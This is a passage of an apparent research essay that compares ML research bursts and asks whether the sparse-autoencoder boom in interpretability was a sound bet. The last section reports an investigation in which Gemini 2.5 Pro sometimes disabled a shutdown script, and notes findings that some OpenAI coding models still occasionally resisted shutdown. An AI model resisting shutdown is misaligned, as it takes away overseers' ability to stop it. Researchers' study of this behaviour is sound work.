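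After enough tuning, most of the losses reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the better of the two original losses. The scores measure how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. A variant called WGAN-GP scored 30 on photographs of celebrities, compared with 55 for that original loss, but 20 on handwritten digits, compared with 7. Another variant, the Wasserstein GAN, did better in the detailed results than the summary suggests. It tied with the original on digits and had a better average score on the other three collections. So some of the progress was real, but it was hard to identify from the original papers because researchers had rarely given every method the same tuning budget.

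*A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2018) partly attributed the "plethora" of variants to the lack of a measure of how GANs fail. A shared benchmark came late. In 2022, eight years after GANs appeared, *StudioGAN* described itself as the first established benchmark of its scale.

By 2025, most research on image generation had moved to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) removed the accumulated tricks from StyleGAN2, a leading GAN, and replaced them with a modern network, a loss from one earlier GAN paper and two penalties from others. The simpler model scored better than StyleGAN2 and compared well with diffusion models. On a test with 1,000 kinds of image, it produced all 1,000, compared with 693 when it used the classic loss.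 Without one of the penalties, training failed. So the many GAN variants contained useful parts, but researchers needed about a decade to find this combination, and testing one change at a time would probably have missed it.

Deep metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that people can search for pictures of the same product or bird species. In a burst of work from 2016, researchers reported that new losses often more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 13 losses on three standard image collections. They started from the same pretrained network each time and tuned every loss on data separate from the test set.

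Most of the improvement disappeared. The 2006 method did best of all on photographs of birds, where the nearest image was the right species 68.1% of the time. On cars it scored 81.8%, compared with 85.5% for the best newer method, and on products it scored 73.1%, compared with 76.2%.

Much of the apparent progress came from a bad baseline. The old methods' low scores seem to come partly from a 2016 paper whose code used only a tiny fraction of the available image pairs. Most later researchers copied those scores instead of running the old methods themselves. Some also compared a new loss on a strong network with old losses on a weak one, and most used the test set to decide when to stop training.

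Musgrave later took part in a much larger study, *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models* (Berton, Musgrave and Masone, 2025), which started with 34 losses and involved tens of thousands of training runs. The choice of loss mattered little on birds and cars, but on larger collections it depended on how much memory was available. The best results came from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that did about as well on birds without further training. Even so, new variants have kept appearing, including *CouCE* (2026), which was tested on the same three collections with network designs from about 2015.

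Neural architecture search automates the design of a network's structure. Interest surged after Zoph and Le's paper in late 2016. Just over two years later, in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) checked whether the leading methods beat random search, which tries designs at random and keeps the best. Earlier researchers had sometimes included this baseline, but in two prominent papers they tried only between one and 24 random designs. Li and Talwalkar could try over 300 with about as much computing as a leading method used, because they stopped training the unpromising ones early.

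On a standard language task, Li and Talwalkar's random search scored 56.4, against a published 56.3 for ENAS, a leading method (lower is better). On a standard image task it made 2.85% errors, against 2.89% for ENAS. A version that reused trained weights across designs scored 55.5 on the language task, but 56.5 when they repeated it with different random seeds. Changing the seeds therefore changed the score by more than the gap between some of the leading methods. They also examined 12 papers from the main conferences and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

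The burst did greatly reduce the compute needed for architecture search. The earliest systems used thousands of days of chip time, whereas Li and Talwalkar's best random search took little more than one day, partly because it used weight sharing, a technique the burst produced. Architecture search has since found practical uses. *Puzzle* (2024) describes how NVIDIA used it to produce versions of large language models that run on a single H100 chip.

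As of 2026, language models can do part of the work of designing neural networks. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model designed a network and listed alternatives for its parts, and a conventional method then searched the combinations. The full system beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks, and the language model's first design alone beat them on 10. The paper also cites several studies that found the set of candidate designs at least as important as the search method.

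The last case is defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. In February 2018, about four years after the first papers on the problem in deep networks, Athalye and colleagues found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that seven defences relied on the same flawed effect. All seven had been accepted for that year's ICLR, a leading conference that had not yet taken place. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later studies defeated over 50 published defences. Researchers responded by setting up public leaderboards with common rules, which improved evaluations more than defences. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge that even the simplest versions of the problem remain largely unsolved after a decade of work.

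### Saliency maps

The closest precedent for SAEs is saliency maps, from earlier interpretability research. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Researchers began making these maps for deep networks in about 2013 and proposed many methods, often guided by how convincing the maps looked.

Five years later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two simple tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which had no real relationship to the images. A map that stays the same in either test can't be explaining what the network learned.

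Two well-known methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed. Results for some other methods depended on the measure used. With integrated gradients, for example, people could still make out the bird in the map after much of the network had been randomized, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the decision. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods that fully passed.

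Researchers still use the tests now that the burst is over. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) teaches them as a minimum standard for any explanation method, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weights test to its own new method. SAE researchers could have used the same idea from the start, but the comparison of SAEs on trained and random language models wasn't published until 2025. The delay is hard to blame on ignorance, because they worked in a neighbouring field and some must have known the earlier result.

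### Convolutional networks after 2012

A convolutional network detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image and combines them into larger ones. The idea dates from the 1980s, but the burst began in 2012 with the ImageNet challenge. The organisers gave every team the same 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and scored the entries on the same unseen test images. An entry got an image right if the correct label was among its five guesses.

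*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the contest's lowest error rates as 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a convolutional network from the University of Toronto lowered the error rate to 16.4%. The runner-up that year, which used older techniques, had an error rate of 26.2%, no better than the best result of 2011, so the older techniques had stopped improving.

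Most of the field switched to deep convolutional networks within a year. The contest had attracted 21 teams in its first three years combined, but 24 entered in 2013, and the vast majority of entries used these networks. Of the 18 teams with a classification score that year, only nine beat the 2012 winner, but 16 beat the 2012 runner-up, so even an unimpressive version of the new method was usually better than the best of the old ones. Oxford's Visual Geometry Group had an error rate of 27.0% with older techniques in 2012 and 15.2% a year later, after it switched.

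According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and then to 3.57% in 2015, which was below a trained person's rate of roughly 5%. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the rate was 2.25%. This burst was one of the best bets in the history of the field, even though it looked like a bandwagon, with a famous early result, a rush of newcomers and the sudden abandonment of rival methods.

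### Transformers and the changes that did not help

The transformer is a network design that lets each word in a text draw information directly from the others. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. By early 2021 it was the standard design for text, and the leading language models still use it in 2026.

Researchers also proposed many improvements to the transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of them in one codebase and compared them with a 223-million-parameter transformer close to the original. They kept the training settings fixed and tested each version on several language tasks, including translation, summarising and answering questions. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference to performance.

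The changes that did help were mostly small, made the model slower or larger, or came from people who had used the same codebase. One small change was a better activation function, the formula that determines how strongly each unit responds. One larger change was the mixture of experts, which adds parameters but uses only some of them for each word. Both are now common in large models. The Evolved Transformer, which came from architecture search, belonged to a group of redesigns that generally did poorly.

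One objection is that fixed settings are unfair to a design that needs different ones. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant to see whether tuning would improve its results. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

The result has held up on larger models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 changes, nearly all newer, on a model of 1.2 billion parameters. After correction for the number of tests, two were clearly better than the baseline and five were clearly worse. One of the two better changes then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each change, so some may do better with tuning. But nearly a decade after the transformer appeared, most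 proposed improvements still make little difference outside the conditions in which their inventors tested them.

The decision to pursue transformers was enormously productive, although transformer research would look like a wasteful bandwagon to someone who saw only these variants. A field can therefore be right to adopt a method and still have too many people refining it.

### What separated the two groups

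A shared benchmark doesn't explain the difference by itself. Metric learning researchers had used the same three image collections for years, and architecture search researchers had two standard tasks. But their new methods were often compared with weak versions of old ones, because the researcher who publishes a new method usually also runs the old one and has little reason to make it do well. In the ImageNet contest, each team tuned its own entry and wanted to win, so every new method was compared with well-tuned rivals.

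| Burst | Boom to reassessment | How strong the competition was | What more computing did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN losses | Over 3 years | Unequal tuning budgets | Let weaker losses catch up |
| Metric learning losses | 4 years | Low scores copied from an old paper | Better general models mattered more than the loss |
| Architecture search | Just over 2 years | 1 to 24 random designs | Let random search catch up |
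| Defences against adversarial examples | About 4 years | Weak tests by the defences' own inventors | No lasting solution |
| Saliency maps | 5 years | No baseline, and maps judged by eye | Not tested |
| Convolutional networks | Every year, by contest | Rivals tuned their own entries | Errors kept falling |
| Transformers | Over 3 years for the variants | Strong existing translation systems | Larger models kept improving |

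The last column suggests that if a method's lead shrinks when the baseline gets the same computing budget, the lead probably came from tuning. The method is probably better if its lead persists or grows when both sides get more computing. The size of the first result also helps distinguish the two cases. The 2012 network won by almost ten points on a task where the old methods had stopped improving, whereas gains in metric learning were often a few points over the previous paper, with no estimate of how much came from chance.

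The benchmark also has to measure something people want. Recognising objects and translating sentences are useful in themselves, so a better score usually meant a better product. A convenient substitute, such as how well a model predicts text, can mislead. Zhao and colleagues found that one change to the transformer made it only 2.4% worse at predicting text but lowered its average accuracy on 12 practical tests by 16 percentage points.

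By these criteria, SAE research in 2024 looked more like the bursts that shrank, because it relied on reconstruction error and had few strong baselines. The method's success on larger models did not show that it had become more useful. The run of new SAE designs especially resembles the run of GAN losses, since in both cases a large comparison found little consistent improvement over earlier versions. But the reassessment of SAEs was faster, at nearly 16 months, than any in the table except ImageNet's annual one.

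### How far the comparison carries over to alignment

We can't estimate how often concentrated effort succeeds from these two successes and four or five disappointments, because nobody chose the cases at random. People remember convolutional networks and transformers because they succeeded, while many failed bursts leave only papers that nobody goes back to check. Disappointments can also be overrepresented, because a study that finds a field's progress was an illusion attracts more attention than one that finds it was real. Musgrave and colleagues list similar findings of illusory progress in recommender systems, information retrieval and neural network pruning, but there is no matching list of fields whose progress was confirmed.

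The two groups also differ in that convolutional networks and transformers were new basic methods, while the GAN and metric-learning studies tested variants of methods that already worked. Among variants, most changes to transformers and GANs added little, but new convolutional designs cut ImageNet errors from 16.4% to under 4% in three years. Refinement can produce large gains when a good test identifies the real improvements. So the poor record of SAE variants is weak evidence about whether it was a good decision to pursue SAEs in the first place, and the success of transformers is no evidence that it was.

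Alignment also has no equivalent of the ImageNet error rate. Rando, Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that researchers studying attacks on language models have to decide what counts as harmful before they can measure success. Attacks on image classifiers had a precise goal and a score anyone could compute, yet defending against them remained largely unsolved, so clear measurement was not enough. A defence has to hold against someone looking for its weak points, whereas an ImageNet classifier only has to be right on most photographs. Some alignment problems are more like defence, because a model that hides its goals may behave well on almost every test. For these problems, a steadily rising average score would be weaker evidence of progress than it was for ImageNet.

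Alignment may also have less time. More than two decades passed before convolutional networks had enough data and computing power, and a few researchers kept working on them while most of the field preferred other methods. Metric learning researchers spent four years on gains that were mostly illusory, which did little harm outside the field. If alignment researchers need a dependable method within a few years, they can't count on a neglected idea maturing in time, or on someone showing in time that reported gains are illusory. Mainstream machine learning could tolerate late corrections partly because it had far more people, and companies would pay for whatever worked. A small field that spends the same four years on variants loses a much larger share of what it could have tried.

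## Judging past research bets without hindsight

Whether the SAE boom was wasteful depends on what researchers could have known when they joined it. Anyone judging it now also knows that SAEs lost most of the 2025 comparisons, and psychologists have found that people are bad at ignoring outcomes they already know.

### How knowing the result distorts judgement

Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. They asked 20 students to rate a series of medical decisions. In one, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the decision higher when they read that the man had survived than when they read that he had died, although the doctor knew the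 same things in both versions. Baron and Hershey asked some participants whether outcomes should count. They said no, but outcomes still affected their ratings. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

Hindsight bias makes people overestimate how likely a known outcome was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students a passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four endings had been. Students who were not told the ending put a British victory at 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put a Gurkha victory at 38%, compared with 21% among those not told the ending. In a second experiment, people asked to answer as if they did not know the ending still rated it too likely. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated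 the second experiment with 890 people and got the same result.

Someone looking back at SAEs is exposed to both biases. They will probably overestimate how likely the disappointment looked in 2023, and they may also judge the people who took the bet more harshly because it disappointed, whatever odds they think it had.

### What a failure says about the odds

Suppose a project requires 10 units of effort and has a 20% chance of producing results worth 100. Its expected return is 20, so it is a good bet even though it has an 80% chance of producing nothing.

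The failure is still evidence that the 20% estimate was too high. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of success at 2%, and the two estimates start out equally credible. One failure raises the credibility of the sceptic's estimate from 50% to only 55%. Ten failures in a row, on separate projects of the same kind, raise it to 88%, because such a run has an 11% chance if the 20% estimate is right and an 82% chance if the 2% estimate is right.

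Researchers may need to change course long before that. If the two estimates are equally credible, the average chance of success is 11%, just above the 10% needed to justify a project. It falls to 10.1% after one failure and 9.2% after two. The first two projects were therefore worth funding even though they failed, but the third is not, unless it would teach something useful for later ones.

For SAEs, it is hard to decide which earlier failures were of the same kind. Saliency maps had already disappointed researchers by 2023, and contrast-consistent search was about to. A researcher who saw SAEs as one more interpretability method should have lowered the odds they gave SAEs of succeeding. One who thought SAEs had a better theory behind them could reasonably have given those failures less weight, and could have added that linear probes, another interpretability method, had worked quite well.

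### What a careful researcher knew in late 2023

The reasons for optimism were the two encouraging papers on small models, the theory of superposition, and measurements suggesting that nearly all single neurons were hard to interpret. Success on large models might have made almost everything else in interpretability easier.

There were also public reasons for doubt. Nobody had tried the method on a large model, and Bricken and colleagues had no satisfactory measure of whether it was working. Sparse dictionaries were an old idea, and mathematicians knew that different ones can often reconstruct the same data equally well, so there might be no single correct list of concepts to find. In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues had pursued much the same aims by training sparse autoencoders on word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems used to represent words. That work had not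 transformed the field in the six years since.

Few people wrote down their odds in 2023, so any figure is a reconstruction. A 5% to 20% chance that SAEs would transform the field seems defensible. In the earlier example with a prize of 1,000 units, the new method was the better choice if its chance of success was above about 6%. With stakes like those, well-informed people could have disagreed about whether the bet was sound, though it would have been worth making across most of the plausible range.

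### Whether the disappointment was "entirely foreseeable"

Dan Hendrycks disagrees. In December 2025, after Nanda and colleagues explained why they had given SAEs a lower priority, he commented that he thought this outcome was "entirely foreseeable". He wrote that he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, and that this was why he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda he wrote with three colleagues.

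"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does not give interpretability its own heading. It groups problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. But the reason Hendrycks gave at the time was milder. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that instead of a broad call for interpretability, they had chosen specific transparency problems that were "more tractable and neglected", such as making models honest. Calling a problem less tractable predicts slower progress on it, while calling it less neglected only means that many people are already working on it.

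The next year, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) went further in *Open problems in AI X-Risk*. They gave transparency the highest of three possible ratings for importance but the lowest for neglectedness and tractability. They wrote that researchers in the area had always struggled to find a solid approach, and that tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the American military's research agency, had produced nothing solid. They also listed many criticisms, but cautioned that they did not necessarily agree with all of them.

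Two of those criticisms fit SAEs well. The first is that progress in machine learning depends on metrics and transparency research had none. Reconstruction error did not really fill that gap. The second is that labelling each of a model's millions of neurons would not necessarily make the model understandable. An SAE's dictionary is also a very long list of parts to label.

Neither text predicts that SAEs would fail or that they would lose to simpler ways of reading activations. The doubts would fit the failure of almost any interpretability method, and they come without probabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside also gave an example of a goal that interpretability researchers had set and missed, which was using transparency tools to find something that another person had hidden in a model. Three of the four teams in the 2025 auditing game later did this, with some help from SAEs.

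Nanda and colleagues think they would have struggled to reach their conclusion confidently without testing SAEs on proxy tasks. They have an obvious motive to say so, since it makes their earlier work look more reasonable, just as Hendrycks has a motive to say the opposite.

Based on the 2022 ratings, Hendrycks had good grounds to expect that a boom in interpretability would draw too many researchers, but weaker grounds to expect that this particular method would disappoint. A problem that is very important, very hard and already crowded may be worth a few people trying long shots, but it is a poor choice for a large group of newcomers.

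### Predictions that Stephen Casper made in advance

Stephen Casper had long criticised interpretability researchers for not producing tools that engineers could use. On 5 May 2024 he published a list of ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do, with a probability for each. Templeton and colleagues published the paper 16 days later. The Manifold prediction-market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces his list.

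| What the paper might do | Casper's probability | Did it? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that features look meaningful to people | 99% | Yes |
| Change the model's behaviour with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| Demonstrate a useful kind of task on a hand-picked example | 80% | Yes |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
| Train a model through its SAE and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No |
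| Show that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities while its SAE is active | 20% | No |
| Detect anomalies from poor reconstruction | 15% | No |
| Train a model to resist disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Find and fix a fault that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| Make arbitrary edits to a model | 5% | No |

The paper did everything Casper had thought more likely than not, and none of the other things he had given probabilities. He then gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each it did not, where p was the probability he had assigned. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed his expectations. He also began to worry that Anthropic's interpretability work was better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety research.

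The score is the number of things the paper did (3) minus the number Casper expected (3.74), so the paper fell short by less than one item. If the items were independent, his probabilities implied a 33% chance that none of the last seven would happen. The exercise is better evidence of his forecasting skill than of a failure by Anthropic.

Several readers defended the paper. One thought it important to know whether the method worked on larger models at all, and later added that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments, but not the one on scale. Another pointed out that a company can miss its profit forecast without making a loss. When someone asked why steering did not count as a practical task, Casper replied that Anthropic had not chosen a set of edits in advance or compared its edits with those of any other technique.

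This was the right criticism, and he had made it before the paper came out. He wrote in his list of predictions that the three likely results would not show that SAEs were competitive with other methods. So eight months before AxBench, he had publicly described the kind of test that SAE research lacked.

Casper did not foresee how the tests would turn out. Later in 2024, traders on a prediction market gave a 63% chance that within a year somebody would use SAEs or a similar method on a practical task and beat the baselines, and Casper thought this was too low. He also gave a 60% chance that the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show that SAEs could find and fix a harmful behaviour about as well as existing methods. The negative result from Farrell and colleagues, on the similar task of removing dangerous knowledge, came out that October. Since one of the best-informed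 critics of interpretability was still optimistic about SAEs a year into the boom, their disappointing results were not entirely foreseeable, although the lack of good comparisons was.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind also raised a useful objection to Casper's second list. He said his colleagues would probably publish a good result on any single item by itself, so the contents of "the next paper" depended on how a team divided up its work. He recommended predicting what would happen by a certain date. The market on the first list did this, and would resolve to "yes" if researchers publicly achieved at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025. It stood at 16% at one point and resolved to "no". But researchers had already achieved three of the ten, so a "yes" required five of the remaining seven, which were hard, and SAEs could have become very useful without meeting that standard.

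### How the verdict has changed with its date

People have judged the decision to work on SAEs differently at different times. In May 2024, Chris Olah, who led the work at Anthropic, told the *New York Times* that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". On 5 August, Christopher Potts of Stanford, who later helped create AxBench, wrote that the field had converged on SAEs too early, without a record of empirical successes to justify it. By 2024–2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, researchers were back to feeling confused and miserable, partly because different teams that mapped the same model reported different results. The mathematics of sparse dictionaries had already given reason to expect this problem.

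Adrià Garriga-Alonso (agarriga) thinks people became too pessimistic about SAEs. He admits that SAEs have not helped his own research at all, but he was not following them at the height of the excitement, so he did not have high hopes for them. He judges them by what they can do now. They explain about 80% of the variation in a model's activations, and many of their features are interpretable. Researchers can also use them to trace a model's computations, treating whatever the SAE misses as a separate error term so they can see when it has left out something important. He suspects that the failure to tell trained networks from random ones is due more to automatic descriptions of features than to SAEs. He also suggests possible improvements, such as using earlier words in a text to decide which features should be active.

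Garriga-Alonso also believes that finding the concepts a model uses is the only way to understand it fully. Cammarata agrees that the field became too pessimistic, but his argument against superposition weakens the case for SAEs. In 2019 he and Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which an image network seemed to spread the concept of a car over unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out, and that he never saw a second example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks a neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape they share.

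If Cammarata is right, SAEs had worse odds in 2023 than almost anyone thought, since they were meant to solve a problem that networks mostly don't have. Betting on them could still have been reasonable, because the measurements available then suggested that networks did have this problem. The bet would be more open to criticism if someone could have checked that premise with little effort. Some of the improvements that made his image network legible probably existed by 2023, so one or two people could perhaps have tried them before a large part of the field relied on the premise.

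His findings would also count against the general pessimism of 2022, though critics doubt that they show this much. *Media Monitor* reports that Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work by Cammarata's company, Goodfire, but notes that outsiders can't tell whether its techniques apply to models with secret architectures.

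The excitement resembles that of 2023. One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If researchers write down their odds now, any boom in studying neurons that follows will be much easier to judge.

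### Bets that succeed by luck

Judging by results also gives credit to people who took bad bets and won. Suppose a bet is worth making only if it has at least a 10% chance of success, and that 50 teams take bets with a 20% chance while another 50 take bets with a 5% chance. On average, the good bets produce 10 successes and the bad ones 2.5, so a fifth of the successes come from bad decisions. Good decisions also account for 40 of the 87.5 failures, or 46%. In this example, a success is fairly good evidence that a team judged well, but a failure is hardly any evidence that it judged badly.

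Some apparent successes don't last either. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels first published their work on SAE probes as "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" After more tests, they reached a much more negative conclusion. If they had stopped after the first post, people might have remembered it as an early sign that the bet on SAEs was paying off.

Forecasters can be lucky in the same way. Someone who doubts every new interpretability method will be right about most of them but won't help anyone find the ones that work. A sceptic deserves credit for foresight only if they gave lower odds to the methods that failed than to those that worked.

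### Reconstructing the bet

A fairer way to judge a past bet is to reconstruct the odds, the best alternative, and the stopping rule as they stood when someone made the bet. The stopping rule is the result that would have made that person give up. Evidence for the odds should come only from documents that existed at the time, and the alternative should be something the same person could have done.

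The stopping rule matters because a long shot takes much less effort if people abandon it promptly. A bet with a 10% chance of success may be worth six months of work but not three years. Nanda and colleagues now aim to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and advise others to extend a fruitless exploration no more than once. They accept that strict limits may miss some breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to keep doing open-ended research. A strict limit in the 1990s would have ended work on convolutional networks. A stopping rule for a whole field should therefore set a time for most researchers to leave, not all of them.

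The table applies the test to a researcher considering a new kind of SAE, with stopping rules that a team could have set at the time.

| | October 2023 | August 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the odds | Two encouraging papers on small models | SAEs can be trained on large models, but no strong comparison exists | Several strong comparisons, mostly negative |
| Best alternative | Other interpretability research | Comparing existing SAEs with linear probes | Probes, steering, or tests of discovery |
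| Possible stopping rule | Stop if the method fails on a large model | Stop if the new design doesn't beat a probe within three months | Stop unless a new idea explains the earlier losses |
| Designing a new SAE | Sound | Hard to defend | Unsound without such an idea |

The judgement about August 2024 doesn't depend on knowing what happened in 2025. Casper had pointed out the missing comparisons in May, and Gemma Scope had just made it possible for outsiders to run them. Ten months into the boom, researchers would have learned very little about whether SAEs were useful from one more SAE design, whichever way the comparisons went. Comparing SAEs with linear probes that autumn would also have been work on SAEs, and it would have been one of the best bets available.

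## How the effort could have been allocated better

The field could have put a few researchers on each new method and added more only after testing it. This would not have required anyone to predict which method would work best, whereas telling researchers in 2023 to skip SAEs would have required knowing the results of the 2025 comparisons.

### Successive halving

Successive halving, which Karnin and colleagues proposed in 2013 for bandit problems, is a simple rule for doing this. Applied to research methods, it has four steps:

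1. Give each method the same small budget.
2. Test all the methods on the same task.
3. Drop the half that did worse.
4. Double the budget of each method that remains, and repeat from step 2 until one is left.

Suppose a funder has 24 researcher-years to divide among eight methods. Each method gets one researcher-year in the first round. The best four then get two more each, and the best two of those get four more each, so every round uses eight researcher-years. The two finalists end up with seven researcher-years each, compared with three under an even split, and the four weakest methods have used only one each.

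In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) used the rule to choose settings for training machine-learning models. It typically reached about the same accuracy as standard approaches ten times faster. They also liked that it needs few tests (only 14 in the example above), which matters when a test takes much longer than the work it assesses. This was the case in SAE research, where a new SAE took a night to train and a fair comparison took months of work.

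The rule can go wrong when a good method starts slowly. Suppose one method will eventually score 80 and another 70. A test is certain to rank them correctly only once each is within 5 points of its final score, which is half the gap between the final scores. If the better method is at 40 when the other is at 60, the rule drops the better one. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that one can never rule out a method as the eventual best without knowing how fast it is approaching its final score.

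According to *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2023), the usual theoretical guarantees assume that an option's average payoff stays the same however often one tries it. They therefore don't cover research methods, which usually improve with work. *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024) studies options that do improve. With k options, a rule with no randomness may get only about 1/k of the best possible reward in the worst case, while a partly random rule can guarantee about 1/√k, apart from a logarithmic factor. This gives some support to the weighted lotteries that Wu and O'Connor suggest for funding, though real methods probably don't behave as badly as the worst case.

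Another precaution is to eliminate candidates at several speeds at once. *Hyperband* (2016) describes a procedure that runs several versions of successive halving, some of which drop candidates sooner than others, because nobody knows beforehand which will suit the problem. In most of its experiments, the version that dropped candidates soonest would have done better alone than the full procedure did.

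Successive halving also needs a common task. A funder could have compared SAEs, linear probes and contrast-consistent search at detecting false statements, but no single score ranks them against RLHF or a theory of corrigibility. Somebody would still have had to divide the money between tasks. A badly chosen task may be worse than none. If the funder had scored methods on reconstruction error, linear probes would have been dropped in the first round because they don't reconstruct anything. Successive halving also always selects a method, even if all of them are useless, so it needs a minimum standard, such as beating the simplest existing method.

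### A staged start for sparse autoencoders

Staging works for a single method too, if the field adds people only after the method does well enough. The table compares a made-up staged plan for SAEs with a made-up boom of 100 people.

| Period | Staged plan | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to March 2024 | 20 people | 100 people |
| April to September 2024 | 50 people | 100 people |
| October 2024 to March 2025 | 100 people, but only if SAEs pass the second test | 100 people |
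| Total if SAEs fail the second test | 35 researcher-years | 150 researcher-years |
| Total if SAEs pass it | 85 researcher-years | 150 researcher-years |

The first test, in spring 2024, would have compared SAEs with linear probes on a small open model. If SAEs had lost, it would have been too early to stop working on them, but the next 50 people would have had the specific task of training good SAEs on a capable open model and repeating the comparison. If SAEs had lost again that autumn, the result would have been much harder to dismiss.

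One hundred people is more than the 10–50 estimated in the 2024 review. If the boom involved 50 people and the staged plan were also halved, the boom would take 75 researcher-years and the staged plan 17.5. If 20–80% of the difference had gone to other alignment research, that research would have gained about 12–46 researcher-years.

Staging delays the method if it succeeds. In the larger example, the staged plan would need nearly eight more months with 100 people to reach 150 researcher-years. Suppose SAEs had a 10% chance of transforming the field. Staging would then have a 90% chance of saving 115 researcher-years, or about 104 on average, and a 10% chance of delaying a transformative method by eight months. If the freed researchers do useful work elsewhere, staging is better unless having the method eight months sooner is worth more than about 1,000 researcher-years. With a 20% chance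 of success, the threshold falls to 460. Someone who thinks the field will need the method very soon could reasonably reject staging. The delay would be shorter, though, if the last people to join add little.

The staged plan would probably also have produced fewer tools. Google DeepMind might have built a smaller Gemma Scope or none, and the second test depended on SAEs of that quality, so the 50 people would have needed a company's computing power. Some discoveries would have come later, such as the signs that models represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing. A comparison with linear probes doesn't measure how useful SAEs are for discoveries like this, so the second test should have included a contest to find something that another team had hidden in a model. Woodside and Hendrycks had already discussed this idea in 2022.

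A test can also reject a good method. If the tests wrongly reject a transformative method one time in four, the expected loss is 25 units for the earlier prize of 1,000 units with a 10% chance of success. Staging is still better in that case, because the 104 researcher-years it saves would be worth about 200 units at the earlier safe project's rate of two units per researcher-year. But if the prize is 10,000 units, the expected loss rises to 250 units, and staging is the worse plan.

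Neural networks proved valuable, but a test in the 1990s might have stopped research on them. A few researchers should therefore keep working on a method that fails, so that they can test it again when conditions change. For SAEs, they could repeat the test whenever a much more capable open model appears. This takes little effort and makes it possible to reverse a wrong decision to cut back on a method.

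### Google DeepMind's working rules

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now builds a similar check into each project. Nanda and colleagues ask researchers to name the real goal of their work, then choose a proxy task where success would convince them that they had come closer to that goal. Reducing reconstruction error failed this standard. A proxy task can be as modest as predicting the effect of changing one part of a model.

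They also try the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been warned that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like resistance to being switched off. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they wrote in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They explained the behaviour without examining any activations. The explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted.

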